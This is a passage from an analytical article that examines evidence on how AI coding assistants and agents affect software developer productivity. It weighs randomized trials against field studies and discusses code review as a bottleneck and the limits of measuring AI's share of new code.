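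The comparison is fairer than it may look. METR describes its task lengths as the time needed by someone with little prior knowledge of the project, such as a new hire, and Google's engineers were also new to the code they received. Both used tasks with automatic checks for success. The exact horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed earlier METR data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 27 hours could therefore mean anything from 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours is about seven times the length of Google's task.

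A time horizon does not measure how much time a developer saves, because someone still has to specify the work and check the result, and METR's tasks are cleaner than most real ones. But a late-2026 agent could plausibly complete such a task by itself, unlike the features Google tested in mid-2024. A new trial would then mostly measure how long engineers take to give instructions and review the code.

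## Does a faster task mean more software delivered?

Many developers spend only about one day a week coding, according to *AI and productivity* (2025), the Engineering Enablement newsletter's account of a discussion with researchers from Microsoft, Google and GitHub. If coding takes eight hours of a 40-hour week, cutting that time by 21% saves about 1 hour 40 minutes, or about 4% of the week.

Other estimates of the share of time developers spend coding vary widely. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024, when Google was recruiting for its trial, and found that coding took about 11% of their week. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code.

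The 29% share depends on what counts as coding. The engineers in Google's trial had to get a service to pass its tests, so their time on task included debugging and testing as well as writing code. Adding those two activities raises the share to 53%. The higher figure may fit the trial's participants better, since more than a third reported at least five hours of development work a day.

| Share of the week that AI speeds up | 21% less time (best estimate) | 40% less time | 3% more time |
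|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (coding, Microsoft survey) | 2.3% of the week freed | 4.4% freed | 0.3% lost |
| 20% (coding, one day a week) | 4.2% freed | 8% freed | 0.6% lost |
| 29% (writing code, 21 developers) | 6.1% freed | 11.6% freed | 0.9% lost |
| 53% (writing, debugging and testing, same developers) | 11.2% freed | 21.3% freed | 1.6% lost |

How much more software engineers deliver depends on how they use the time saved. If each change still needs the same meetings, design and review, saving 4.2% of the work per change allows 4.4% more changes. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 25%, because the other four fifths of the work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Engineers could instead spend all the saved time coding and write 27% more code, but their colleagues would then have more code to review.

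### Google's field study

Google has also measured output in ordinary work. In January 2026, Tabachnyk and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, published an analysis of Transform Code, the feature that edits code in response to a written request. They compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with about 18,000 who had not started by the end of that year.

The adopters chose to use the feature and may have been more productive anyway, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in output instead of levels. Suppose adopters go from 10 change lists a month to 13, while non-adopters go from 8 to 9. The method subtracts the non-adopters' increase of 1 from the adopters' increase of 3 and attributes the remaining 2 to the feature. Subtracting each group's starting level removes lasting differences between the groups, and subtracting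 the non-adopters' increase removes anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday.

Because developers adopted the feature in different months, the researchers made this comparison separately for each month's adopters and averaged the results. They also adjusted for role, region, seniority, time at the company and the kind of code each developer worked on. The method assumes that the two groups' output would have followed parallel trends without the feature. Their trends did not differ significantly in the months before adoption.

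After adoption, throughput rose by 17.5%, with a confidence interval from 15.9% to 19.0%. Sessions in which developers left the editor to look something up became 3.6% shorter on average. Active coding time per change list, adjusted for size, did not change significantly. The gain in throughput was largest in the first two months and smaller but still positive later. The researchers suggest the larger early gain could be a novelty effect.

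The interval is narrow because the study included so many developers. It accounts for chance variation but not for any unmeasured differences between adopters and non-adopters.

### Why did throughput rise if coding was no faster?

Developers in the trial spent less time per task with the AI features, while the field study found more change lists and no clear change in the time each one took. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the trial's interval includes zero. The trial also tested three features together. One of them, code completion, runs automatically, so both groups in the field study probably had it already. If code completion produced most of the trial's time saving, a study of Transform Code would not detect that saving.

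Shorter lookups could not have freed enough time to explain the 17.5% increase in change lists, if each one took as much coding time as before. Someone who codes eight hours a week would need about 1.4 more hours of coding to produce the extra change lists. A 3.6% saving in lookup time frees that much only for someone who spends 39 hours a week looking things up.

The researchers found roughly similar effects when they analyzed change lists of different sizes separately, which is some evidence that developers didn't simply submit smaller change lists.

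A more plausible explanation is that developers adopted the feature when they were starting to write more code anyway. A developer who finishes planning a project and starts to code will submit more change lists and have more reason to try an editing feature. Both changes happen at once, so checking the months before adoption would not reveal this bias. A burst of coding would also explain why the gain was largest at first.

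Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge that the phase of a developer's work could have influenced when they adopted the feature, and that the exact size of the effect is uncertain. They argue that an effect lasting several months is more likely to be genuine, but a coding phase can last that long too. The estimate also stayed similar when they excluded developers whose coding time had changed a lot, which is better evidence, though a developer whose coding time rose by 17.5% might not have been excluded.

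Low use of the feature is another reason for doubt. After later improvements, users made an average of 11 requests a week and accepted 68% of the suggested edits, or seven or eight a week. Use had been growing quickly, so it was probably lower in 2024. So few small edits seem unlikely to produce 17.5% more change lists, and the study probably overstates the feature's effect.

Tabachnyk and colleagues see the focus on everyday work as their study's main advantage. They cite Google's trial among studies whose fixed tasks are "very limited in representing an actual developer's work week". That is a fair criticism of its relevance, but its comparison is more trustworthy because Google assigned the groups at random. A field experiment can study everyday work and also assign developers at random, as Cui, Demirer and colleagues did when they found 26% more completed tasks. Google's researchers write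 that long experiments are costly and require some developers to go without the features for a long time.

### Coding agents and code review

Several studies from 2026 measure how output changed when developers started using coding agents. None randomized access to the tools, so differences in who adopted them, and when, could affect all of the results.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms covering January 2021 to March 2026. They applied difference-in-differences at the level of the firm, comparing early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. In the August 2026 version, assistants that suggest code raised commits by 9% but had no statistically significant effect on lines of code or pull requests. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

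The amount of work the firms finished rose much less. Chen and Stratton measured it by counting the issues and larger projects that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Issues might have become larger, which would hide a gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer. They found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed.

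Code review appears to be the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to check, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Reviews also took longer and involved more comments. The results are consistent with finished work having grown by around 4%, as in the working-week example, but not with it having grown as fast as the amount of code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted code completion and two kinds of agents made 180% more commits, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately overall, but their total use did not.

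To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as combining the previous stage's output with human effort. Their results imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. For example, suppose that code and review contribute equally to a stage and review stays fixed. Doubling the code then raises the stage's output by about a fifth, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Agents could raise this limit if they also did some of the reviewing.

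In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's early 2026 rollout of these agents. Engineers who used them in the first full week of January merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than a forecast based on colleagues who never used them, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Everyone already had AI in their editor, so this gain is on top of older tools. But the earliest users were probably unusually keen, and merged pull requests do not measure how useful the changes were.

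*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which rose from 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Throughput rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised throughput by 46% by the end of the period, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Using the same method as Google's field study, they estimated an average gain of about 18%, which was not statistically significant.

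The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The larger problem was in review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped by relying more on automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, but that measure can miss defects that appear later.

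### Why AI's share of code is not a measure of productivity

Google now uses AI to write far more of its code than it did during the trial. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). He also described a shift from prompting AI to supervising teams of agents, whereas engineers using the mid-2024 features still did most of the work themselves.

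A higher share of AI-generated code does not necessarily mean more software. Suppose an engineer and an AI tool each write 50 lines of a feature, so the AI share is 50%. If the tool had written 150 lines to do the same job, its share would have been 75%. The feature would be no better, and a reviewer would have twice as much code to read. The share also doesn't account for the time engineers spend writing instructions or fixing mistakes.

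The share of code attributed to AI also depends heavily on how a company calculates it. For four weeks in March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues put the share from AI completions at 28.7% if pasted text is included in the total and 70.6% if it is not. These figures imply that pasted text made up about 59% of all characters counted. Google's company-wide 75% may use yet another definition, so comparing it with either figure would not show how much AI use had grown.

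In *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, Fraga (2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai considered the percentage of code written by AI less relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a systematic review, found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, though a typical study used only five. Even "completion time" can mean measured minutes, a developer's estimate of the percentage saved, or a rating on a scale. Two studies that both report a 20% gain may therefore have measured different things.

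The choice of measure also affects how favorable the results look. Wittig and colleagues found that studies of developers' opinions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests more often showed no effect or a negative one. They considered the studies too different to average. Maier and colleagues did calculate an average effect, but in standard deviations, which a manager cannot convert into hours saved or software delivered.
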